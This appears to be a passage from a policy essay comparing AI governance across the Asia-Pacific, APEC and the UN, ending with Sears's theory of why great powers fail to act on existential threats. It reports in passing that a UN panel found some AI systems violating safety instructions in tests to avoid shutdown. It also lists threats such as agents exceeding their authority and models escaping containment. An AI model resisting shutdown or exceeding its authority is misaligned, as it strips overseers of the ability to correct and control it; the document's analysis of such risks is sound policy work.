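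According to Nachiappan (2026), in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, most Southeast Asian governments want to use AI to raise productivity, improve public services and attract investment. Most are not trying to build the world's best models. American companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services are building much of the region's cloud infrastructure, while the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba are strong in telecommunications and online commerce. Malaysia welcomes investment from both countries' companies. Indonesia relies on American cloud services and Huawei's telecommunications equipment, and it hedges between the United States and China.

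ASEAN's AI policy consists mainly of voluntary guidance. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024), extended to generative AI in 2025, covers dangers such as false answers, deepfakes, fraud, privacy breaches and bias. ASEAN leaders also agreed in 2025 to set up a regional AI safety network. A binding regional law would be hard to agree on and harder to apply, because ASEAN works by consensus and its members range from Singapore to countries with very few AI specialists. In an essay summarised by Nachiappan, Jose Miguelito Enriquez thinks voluntary guidance could still keep national rules compatible. Members can also go further, as Vietnam did with a binding AI law that took effect in March 2026.

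Nachiappan finds that regional policy debates still give more weight to investment and competitiveness than to lost jobs, online harms and surveillance, even though we would expect governments with such a broad idea of security to pay close attention to AI's effect on jobs. In Malaysia, forecasts suggest that AI will disrupt a significant share of jobs within a decade, although most businesses there still use only basic digital tools. The regional tradition helps explain why officials describe economic growth as security, but they have been slower to treat the harm that AI-driven growth could cause as a security issue.

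### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

Singapore has no general AI law. Its government publishes voluntary frameworks for companies, and in January 2026 it added one for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The framework advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and to have a person approve important actions. The government is therefore partly concerned with control of AI, but at the level of workplace errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or paying the wrong supplier.

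Singapore's government is stricter where it sees a danger to politics. A 2024 law bans digitally altered videos that misrepresent candidates during elections. The country has a small, ethnically mixed population and a history of communal riots, so its leaders have long treated false information as a security problem.

Singapore's economy depends on being open to everyone. Manoj Harjani, another contributor to Nachiappan's volume, expects the country to stay closely tied to American technology while keeping its economic links with China. A framework that companies anywhere can adopt suits this position better than a law that forces them to choose a side.

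### Japan, South Korea and India

Much of Japanese policy treats falling behind in AI as a bigger danger than moving too fast. The country's main AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, aims to increase research and use of AI, which it describes as important for both the economy and national security. For that reason, it makes keeping AI research capacity inside Japan a basic principle. The act also mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as risks. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the act contains no fines.

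Japan has taken a more cautious position abroad. As chair of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test whether their models have offensive cyber capabilities, can copy themselves, or can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The G7 published the code two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

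South Korea regulates AI through a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It aims to protect people's rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Those that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, must also manage its risks. Developers of very large models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life.

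The act is weaker in practice than this list suggests. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines. The act also exempts AI used only for defence or national security. Still, it imposes a legal duty on frontier developers that American federal law did not impose when the act took effect.

India has decided against a general AI law for now. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which its electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and they favour responsible innovation over cautionary restraint. The guidelines name serious dangers, including malicious use, loss of control and threats to national security, but the government has acted most firmly against deepfakes. Rules from February 2026 require labels on realistic AI-generated content and give platforms three hours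 to remove unlawful material after an official order.

India is also more willing than most Southeast Asian countries to treat foreign technology as a rival's tool. After a deadly border clash with China in 2020, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, saying they threatened its sovereignty and security. For AI, however, officials put more emphasis on widening access and building capacity at home, which were also main themes of the 2026 summit in New Delhi.

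### Australia's expert assessment

Australia provides a rare attempt to put numbers on AI as a national-security risk. The study's authors describe it in The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). They borrowed the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment, which ranks emergencies by how likely they are and how much harm they would do, because Australia had no national assessment of its own. Sixty-four experts in AI and governance then judged five threats:

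- **Unreliable agents:** people rely on AI agents that are incompetent or make things up.
- **Unauthorised behaviour:** an agent pursues goals its user did not set, or exceeds its authority.
- **Misuse of open-weight models:** someone removes the safety measures from a downloadable model or adds dangerous abilities to it.
- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** AI makes it easier for more people to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction.
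- **Loss of control:** a laboratory loses control of a model that copies itself, improves itself or escapes containment.

For each one, the experts estimated the chance that it would cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic costs) within five years. They also estimated how bad the harm would be if it happened.

The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority. They put its likelihood at 40–50 per cent and expected it to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic damage, a year in Australia. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20 per cent, which made it comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence when measured against the British assessment. All five threats ranked above terrorist attacks on public transport. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93 per cent of the experts rated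 the government's measures inadequate.

The figure for loss of control refers to an incident that kills at least ten people or costs more than $20 million, which is far short of human extinction. A software failure could cost that much without killing anyone. The estimates are also judgements about events with almost no track record, and people who work on AI governance may be more worried about AI than other risk specialists are. The comparison with pandemics adds uncertainty because it sets Australian opinions beside a British assessment. The study is therefore better evidence of which dangers specialists consider serious than of how likely each one is.

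The paper's argument about responsibility does not depend on the exact numbers. Australia has one regulator for AI in medical devices and another for AI in aircraft, but the paper found that no one was responsible for general-purpose AI. It recommended an Australian institute to test models, legal duties for developers, and wider coverage of AI under the law that protects critical infrastructure. It also argued that Australia should use diplomacy to urge both the United States and China to be cautious, as it had during the nuclear arms race.

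The Australian government accepted part of this. Its *National AI Plan* of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws and regulators, and the government dropped an earlier proposal for compulsory guardrails on high-risk AI. But it also promised about A$30 million for an AI safety institute. Australia had joined the international network of institutes a year earlier without having its own, so it might well have created one without the study.

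Australia also acts on fears about China. In February 2025, it banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on the advice of its security agencies, and it develops military AI with the United States and Britain under the AUKUS defence partnership.

### Sovereign AI as a security claim

"Sovereign AI" means AI that a country can build or run with models, data and computing under its own control. Supporters often present it as industrial policy, but it is also a security framing. The referent object, or thing to be protected, is the state's ability to keep working and make its own decisions. The danger is that a foreign company or government could switch off a model that hospitals and ministries depend on, read the data that passes through it or influence its answers.

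This worry was fairly abstract until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic made two of the company's models unavailable for almost three weeks. A foreign hospital that relied on them would have had no domestic authority to appeal to. Chinese models could pose a similar problem, since China's draft export controls would let officials decide which foreign customers may buy the weights of the most advanced models.

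The claim is closer to risk-based than to threat-based securitisation. Its supporters need to show only that dependence would allow Washington or Beijing to cut their country off, not that either is planning to. Governments usually respond by funding domestic models and data centres. In 2024, India approved more than 100 billion rupees (over $1 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing and supports Indian models. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to compete to build a national model that would perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading systems.

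Governments disagree about how much foreign technology a sovereign model may contain. In January 2026, South Korea eliminated Naver, one of its largest technology companies, from the competition because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A few months earlier, Singapore's national AI programme had built a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. South Korea considered building the model at home necessary for sovereignty, while Singapore accepted a foreign model as long as it could run the adapted version on its own computers and make it work in local languages.

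The Singaporean approach is cheaper and protects against a sudden loss of access, because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. But it offers less protection against flaws or biases that the original developer put in. The Korean approach handles that problem better but still depends on foreign hardware. In October 2025, the American chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the South Korean government and Korean companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has spent years telling governments that every country needs sovereign AI, which may be sound advice but would probably lead those that follow it to buy Nvidia's chips.

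Independence also conflicts with defence. A country that faces AI-assisted cyberattacks needs models good enough to find flaws in its systems before attackers do, and the best ones are foreign. A domestic model is most useful for routine public services that must continue during a dispute. But using a foreign frontier model to find flaws in the national power grid may protect the country better than using a weaker domestic one.

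### Military AI has its own rules

These governments do think about military rivals, but they tend to handle military AI in documents and meetings separate from their civilian AI laws. Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, partly because the country has fewer young people to recruit and partly because other armed forces were adopting the technology. South Korea has the same shortage of recruits and a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour.

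South Korea nevertheless hosted an international summit on responsible military AI in September 2024. About 60 countries endorsed its non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which calls for human control and involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons, and for preventing AI from helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. China took part but did not endorse the document. In February 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers agreed on a joint statement about cooperation on military AI. A country can therefore prepare to use AI against a rival while trying to agree on limits to the technology's most dangerous uses.

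### What APEC adopted in Shenzhen

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and most large Southeast Asian countries. India is not one of them. APEC makes no binding decisions, but its texts show what language these governments can agree on.

In 2025, APEC leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 that presents AI mainly as a source of productivity, prosperity and resilience. China, which chaired APEC in 2026, tried to add more about safety. That July, a forum of ministers, officials, researchers and business leaders in Chengdu issued a statement with four priorities, the first listed being "the secure development and deployment of AI" (APEC, 2026).

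China then proposed a leaders' statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being. APEC described the proposal on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). The proposal called for safe and trusted development, wider use of AI in health care, education and energy, and action on digital divides. The Egyptian outlet Elbalad (2026) reports that it also addressed the risks of unsafe development. The next day, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

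The leaders adopted a statement on 19 November (Xinhua, *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity*, 2026), but it differed greatly from the proposal, as published accounts and the final APEC text (2026) show.

| | Chengdu forum, 24 July | China's proposal, 16 November | Leaders' statement, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | AI | AI | "Digital and emerging technologies" |
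| Safety | Secure development and deployment | Safe and trusted development | Nothing on AI safety |
| Access | Wide participation and shared benefits | Narrower digital divides | Better connections, digital skills and training |
| Development | Responsible adoption and innovation | Use in health care, education and energy | Jobs, small businesses, trade and public services |

The adopted statement uses "AI" only in the name of the earlier AI Initiative, and "safety" only once, in a phrase about health and safety at work. The leaders' main declaration, APEC's *Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), goes slightly further. It encourages governments to address data breaches, online scams and the malicious use of technology, but its passages on technology do not mention loss of control.

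The change of name seems to have come from a dispute over wording. According to Jiji Press' *ＷＴＯ・多国間重視は見送り* (2026), the Trump administration wanted the text to call AI "super intelligence", and other members apparently disagreed. A vaguer phrase let everyone sign. This doesn't fully explain why the safety language also disappeared, since the leaders could have called for the safe development of "digital and emerging technologies". ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) describes AI regulation as an important point of contention between China and the United States, so the leaders may have dropped the safety passages for that reason.

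Development and access stayed in the final text because almost every member wants them and they require nothing of the two countries that lead in AI. Most Asia-Pacific governments had accepted stronger language on safety elsewhere. This text needed the agreement of 21 economies, so it was limited to what the most reluctant one would sign and is poor evidence of how much the others care about safety.

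### Does the West fear catastrophe while Asia fears for its security?

Several Asia-Pacific governments have joined international efforts to address severe AI risks since 2023. This record fits poorly with the common view that Western governments worry about catastrophic AI while Asia-Pacific governments worry about national security and stability. South Korea co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, and Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines and Singapore all signed the summit's ministerial statement on severe risks from frontier models. Four of the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes were from the region.

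Singapore also brought together researchers whose governments were barely cooperating. In April 2025, it hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from American and Chinese institutions and leading AI companies. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the work into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It argues that rivals have a shared interest in some of this research, much as competing aircraft makers share accident information because a crash hurts confidence in all of them. Better ways to detect an escaping model would help both the United States and China without giving either much of an advantage.

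The consensus is an agreement among researchers and does not require any government to fund the work or act on the results. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophic risk is a Western concern, especially since the host government chose the subject.

Western policy has moved in the other direction, as the American export controls and the renaming of Britain's institute show. British ministers have also argued for more national control over AI, which is close to what South Korea and India mean by sovereign AI. Australia fits on both sides of the supposed divide, since its experts assessed loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks together as risks to national security.

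Governments in the region also differ widely, from South Korea's binding duty for frontier developers to India's voluntary measures, so any account of a single "Asian approach" would omit most of what they have decided.

The remaining contrast is one of emphasis. Talk of human extinction has been most prominent among scientists, companies and politicians in the United States and Britain, where several of the leading laboratories are. Other Asia-Pacific governments talk more about access, development and dependence. With the partial exceptions of Japan, Australia and India, they are also less willing than the United States to build AI policy around a named rival.

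A country's position in the industry probably explains how its government frames AI better than its culture does. Nachiappan notes that fewer than ten laboratories produce over 80 per cent of frontier models. A government that hosts one of them can consider slowing it down, but governments that host none worry more immediately that somebody else will decide what they may use. If the leading countries want these governments to support limits on frontier AI, they will probably have to offer dependable access to the models within those limits.

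## Do governments that use the same words share the same norms?

A bargain that exchanged reliable access to frontier models for limits on those models would work only if the governments involved meant roughly the same thing by "safe". Nearly all of them say that AI should be safe, but they share a norm only if they also agree on what they are protecting, what threatens it, who has the authority to act and what counts as a breach.

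Two governments could both promise that companies will release only safe chatbots, yet mean different things by "safe". One might worry about patients following bad medical advice and expect courts to make the company pay. The other might worry about public order and expect a ministry to check what the chatbot tells people about politics. Either government could keep the promise as it understands it while the other accuses it of cheating.

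### Word networks in European, American and Chinese policy

Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang looked for this kind of mismatch in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, published in January 2026. They collected official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a program to record which terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window, then built a network for each government that linked terms that were strongly enough associated.

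Guo and Zhang relied on three measures:

- **Degree centrality** is the share of the other terms in the network to which a term is linked. They read a high score as a sign of what a government sees as the main problem.
- **Eigenvector centrality** also counts links, but links to well-connected terms count for more. They read the top scorers as the places where a government exercises its power.
- **Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI)** shows whether two terms appear together more often than chance would produce.

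The formula for the last one is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

where *P(x)* is the share of windows that contain term *x*, and *P(x,y)* is the share that contain both terms. The score is 1 if the terms never appear apart, 0 if they meet as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never meet. For example, if "safety" is in 100 of 1,000 windows and "health" is in 50, chance would put them together in five. If they are together in 40, which is eight times as many, the score is about 0.65.

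| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term (degree) | "High risk", 0.367 | "Risk", 0.388 | *Anquan* (safety and security), 0.286 |
| Highest eigenvector score | "Conformity assessment", 0.455 | "Education", 0.437 | "Generative synthesis" (AI-made content), 0.484 |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" (NPMI) | "Health", 0.517 | "Robustness", 0.383 | "Stability", 0.242 |
| What the government regulates, on Guo and Zhang's reading | A product to certify | A system to make reliable | Infrastructure to keep in political order |

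On this reading, European officials treat AI much as they treat medical devices or machinery. "High risk" is a legal category, and systems in it must pass an assessment before they can be sold. American officials oversee AI separately in sectors such as education, employment and finance, and ask how well a system performs. Chinese officials supervise services that generate content and ask whether the output could disturb society.

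Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different objects, and that their institutions have no common measure for comparing the results. Officials can read each other's documents, but the word "safety" triggers a certification procedure in Brussels, a risk assessment in Washington and a filing with regulators in Beijing. A company that sells one chatbot in all three places might hold a European certificate from which a Chinese regulator could learn nothing about the chatbot's effect on social stability.

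### How much can the word counts prove?

The European finding is solid. "Health" appeared in 975 windows, 715 of which also contained "safety". The American finding is much weaker. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" appeared in exactly 15 windows of the American texts, as did "reliability", the second-closest neighbour. The claim that American officials understand safety as robustness therefore seems to be based on a sentence or two.

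The NPMI scores also can't be compared between countries, because a very common word gets low scores with everything. *Anquan* is so frequent in the Chinese texts that even "rights and interests", which never appeared without it, scored only 0.225. "Stability" in fact appeared with *anquan* in 128 of its 135 windows.

The word for safety has the same degree centrality in all three governments' networks. The published scores fit networks of 50 terms. If that is the correct size, the word for safety had links to 14 of the 49 other terms in each network, while "risk" had links to 19 in the American network and "high risk" had links to 18 in the European one. Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as the only bridge between technical and political terms in China. But on the paper's measure of how often a term connects others, *anquan* scores 0.051, far below "algorithm" at 0.286.

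Language accounts for part of the Chinese result. *Anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so we would expect it to appear near words about public order. A fairer comparison would combine "safety" and "security" in the English texts before counting. "Security" is already the second-closest neighbour of "safety" in the European texts.

The choice of texts creates a bigger problem. Guo and Zhang give examples of their documents but don't list them all, and they compare a binding law on products with a diplomatic initiative, which is a different kind of text. None of the 49 American terms they report concerns China, chips, exports or weapons, so their network leaves out the threat-based half of American policy. It does include Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. The paper's "market-liberal" label also hardly fits an administration whose instructions took two commercial models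 offline.

Guo and Zhang accept that policy texts record an ideal and that daily practice may differ, yet they conclude that aligning the three systems would be prohibitively costly. They also argue that rivalry can't explain the divergence, because the governments aren't competing over a single asset. Word patterns can't establish either point, and the United States and China do compete over the same chips and many of the same customers.

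A Tsinghua University scholar gives a more political explanation in the Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), arguing that because nobody can yet prove which AI danger is the greatest, each power promotes the definition that suits its strengths. Talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies indispensable partners in controlling it. Talk of trustworthy AI favours Europe's experience as a regulator, and calling AI safety a global public good supports China's case against Western dominance. This account explains sudden changes better than Guo and Zhang's. American institutions were much the same in 2023 and 2026, but the White House went from managing AI risks to calling an AI takeover a hoax.

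The scholar thinks a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and would let different models of governance compete. That is reasonable for chatbots' political answers or hiring software, where a country's mistakes mostly harm that country. It is a poor plan for an AI agent that attacks computers abroad, because the agent would also harm countries with better rules.

### Three norms with wide support

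The United States, China, Europe and many smaller states share at least three norms as well as vocabulary, though each norm is incomplete.

| Norm | Broadly agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| People should keep control of AI | AI systems should not act beyond human direction | Which people, and what counts as losing control |
| Developers should test advanced models before release | Somebody should look for dangerous abilities in advance | Whether testing is compulsory, what it covers and who sees the results |
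| Criminals and terrorists should not gain dangerous capabilities | Companies should not help them with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Whether states may have the same capabilities, and whether to restrict downloadable models |

Human control is the easiest norm to endorse. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai calls for AI that "always remains under human control", and British ministers use nearly the same words. Even Trump's remark that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs is a claim about human control. But a president's personal discretion, supervision by the Communist Party and oversight by an independent inspector are very different kinds of control, and a government could satisfy one while violating another.

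The EU and China have made some AI tests compulsory. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US government's AI testing institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The details are less alike. In his June 2026 order, Trump invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but he ruled out compulsory licensing and didn't specify what officials should test for. Chinese tests mostly check for political content. American and Chinese officials could both report that a model had passed its tests even if they had tested for entirely different things.

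Agreement is strongest on private misuse, because no government has to give anything up. The Shanghai statement calls on leading companies to equip their models with guardrails and mentions threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. American officials had the same worry about Claude Mythos that spring. Both governments agree on what they are protecting and what threatens it, and each accepts that the other has authority over companies on its own territory. Some breaches would also be obvious, such as a company knowingly selling a criminal gang a model that writes malicious code.

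These may be overlapping interests rather than shared norms. A government that accepts a norm can't simply dismiss criticism when it breaks that norm, and neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted the other's right to judge its conduct on AI. Overlapping interests may still be enough for some practical work. One speaker in a United Nations transcript called for "minimum practical compatibility" in terminology, testing and incident reporting, with each country keeping its own legal priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a mechanism to help different rules work together.

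Such projects would also test Guo and Zhang's argument. If laboratories in three countries can run the same test for cyberattack skills and all trust the results, then at least that part of safety is commensurable.

### Military exemptions and human rights

The common minimum leaves out much of what human-rights lawyers care about, including discrimination and surveillance. Security framings make it harder to protect people from these harms, partly because governments exempt their security agencies from their own rules.

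The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence and doesn't require governments to apply it when they are protecting national-security interests, although other human-rights law still binds them. The UN also separates military from civilian AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created its two new AI bodies, confines both to the non-military domain. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) shows that negotiators added this limit explicitly in June 2025. A separate General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers weapons and military support systems but not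 civilian AI.

The same software for recognizing faces in a crowd can help police find a suspect or help an intelligence service follow a journalist. The EU's AI Act strictly limits the police use, but it doesn't apply when an agency uses the software exclusively for national security.

There are reasons for the exemptions. Armed forces can't disclose everything they do, the laws of war already apply to them, and governments would probably have taken much longer to agree on the UN bodies if the mandate had covered weapons. But the exemptions remove outside scrutiny where a mistake or abuse could be deadly, and they give officials an incentive to label doubtful uses as national security.

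Tanner and colleagues report that the American memorandum of 5 June 2026 on national-security AI makes accountability one of its four principles and orders an update to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. But it also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that refused to let its model help with mass surveillance could lose its government business for applying a human-rights norm.

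Fairness also loses priority in less visible ways. When Britain turned its AI Safety Institute into a security institute, it dropped bias from the institute's work. Biased software rarely threatens a state's survival, so a security institute has little reason to study it, even when it affects many job applicants or benefit claimants.

Governments also differed on human rights at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the statements they submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human-rights law. Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights.

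Leaving human rights out of a joint statement is only weak evidence of disagreement about them, though. Uruguay, which included human rights when it spoke for itself, also delivered the Group of 77 (2026) statement that left them out. That statement does call human oversight, safeguards against bias and respect for international law "essential". The group's members may agree on many of the protections and disagree mostly about authority, specifically whether foreign governments or courts should judge them by human-rights law.

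### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue together, by consensus, in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China each have two. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel assesses evidence but may not tell governments what to do.

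By February 2026, when the Assembly voted to appoint the members, the United States had turned against both bodies. Its representative called them "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to UN efforts to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The vote was 117 to 2, with two abstentions, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. China supported the panel but urged it to make capacity-building a core issue.

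In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory tests in order to avoid being shut down. It reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The report also covers sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs, and the loss of languages and cultures.

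Extinction warnings and national-security strategies rarely treat all of these as one subject. Because the panel's account is broad, more governments can accept it, but they can also choose the dangers they prefer. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but the evidence may arrive too late.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The United States, despite its objection, sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes them. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

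- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing, data and skills require investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially children's safety, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

These statements are broad enough that few delegates would object to them. None defines a breach or gives anyone the authority to respond to one. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel has also begun publishing shorter briefs on particular subjects. By late 2026 the UN had produced a common body of evidence and a list of shared concerns, but no rules.

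### "First and foremost, a development issue"

Many developing countries think the great powers are arguing about the wrong problem. The Group of 77 calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and expects the next divide between countries to concern the capacity to shape the technology as well as access to it. The group wants permanent programmes to build that capacity, voluntary funding for them, and technology transfer. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that such countries may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their national data.

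Developing countries have good reason to complain about who makes the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, found that seven countries belonged to all of the international AI governance efforts it sampled, while 118 belonged to none. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, told UN News in *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that developing countries fear falling too far behind to catch up. To such a government, a global limit on frontier AI could look like a way to make the current ranking of countries in AI permanent.

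Their objection applies to both great powers, but governments and activists express it differently. The Group of 77 speaks together with China, so its statement criticises the concentration of AI without naming Chinese companies. Two civil-society networks were blunter, accusing "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" of dominating AI and consolidating neocolonial structures in a joint statement described in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). ASEAN's governments resist more quietly. Nachiappan finds that their common frameworks deliberately borrow from several foreign models without aligning with any.

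The United States and China are making rival offers to other countries. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and minerals, had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that, after Washington's action against Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. China's AI cooperation organisation promises to help countries build domestic capability, but participants noted that it had few African members and no clear commitments. Some feared that the two projects together would push countries to choose sides.

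When the organisers of the Geneva meeting asked governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups for their priorities beforehand, only governments ranked capacity-building first. Most of the others chose safety, which weakens the case for putting development first. The Group of 77 also demands "policy space", which can protect a poor country from rules written by rich ones but can equally protect a government that wants to monitor its critics. Poor countries also have much to lose from unsafe AI. The UN panel found that many of the harms fall most heavily on people already disadvantaged, and a hospital with no computer-security staff is an easy target for an AI-assisted attack.

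Development and safety can support each other. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, so training evaluators in Kenya or Uruguay would both build capacity and improve oversight. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access, together with the ability to govern it, as the theme most likely to produce commitments at the Dialogue.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a wider UN review that September, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. The co-chairs could probably get agreement on access and training, but agreement on who may inspect a frontier laboratory, or on what should happen when a model fails a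 test, would require the United States and China to accept an outside authority.

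## Why do great powers rarely act together on threats to humanity?

In 1946, American officials proposed that a United Nations agency should own the world's uranium and run every atomic plant with military uses. Talks with the Soviet Union failed within months, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Nathan Sears made this failure a central case in his doctoral dissertation on why states so often neglect dangers to everyone. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier (2023).

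### Sears's theory

In earlier work, Sears argued that a state can't protect itself from a catastrophe that ends civilisation, however strong its army is. He therefore proposed "existential security", a policy framework for protecting humankind. National security relies on military force and the balance of power, whereas existential security would rely on states jointly restraining themselves. Sears also redefined a great power as a state that can destroy humanity, and counted three: the United States, Russia and China.

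The dissertation tries to explain why these states rarely adopt such a policy. No world authority can speak for humanity and act on its behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Two accounts of security compete for their leaders' belief: that states must limit the technology together to protect everyone, or that the nation must get it before a rival does. Sears used three variables to explain which account prevails:

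1. **The stability of the distribution of power.** If the balance is shifting, or a new technology could shift it, leaders fear that restraint will leave them behind.
2. **The power and interests of domestic actors.** Scientists, generals, companies and officials promote different accounts, and some of them have much better access to the people who decide.
3. **Leaders' beliefs about threats.** A president may fear the technology, the rival or both, and what matters is which fear is greater.

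When these conditions favour the national account, macrosecuritisation (securitisation on behalf of humanity) fails. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that draws on Sears's dissertation, quotes his definition of failure, in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger to humanity and a way to survive it, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". This standard is more demanding than the Copenhagen School's, which requires only that the audience accept the threat and the measures. Governments could agree that humanity is in danger and sign a treaty, but still fail by Sears's definition if the treaty did not work.

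Sears surveyed ten issues and studied atomic energy, biological weapons and AI in detail. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists four of the ten as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The other six were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

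### International control of atomic energy, 1942–1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and start talks on controlling it. Roosevelt came away suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk, though Bohr thought he had made an impression on him. But after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, international control became official American policy.

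*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the policy changed. In March 1946, a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the Manhattan Project, drafted a plan for an international authority that would own all uranium mining and refining and carry out all dangerous atomic work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

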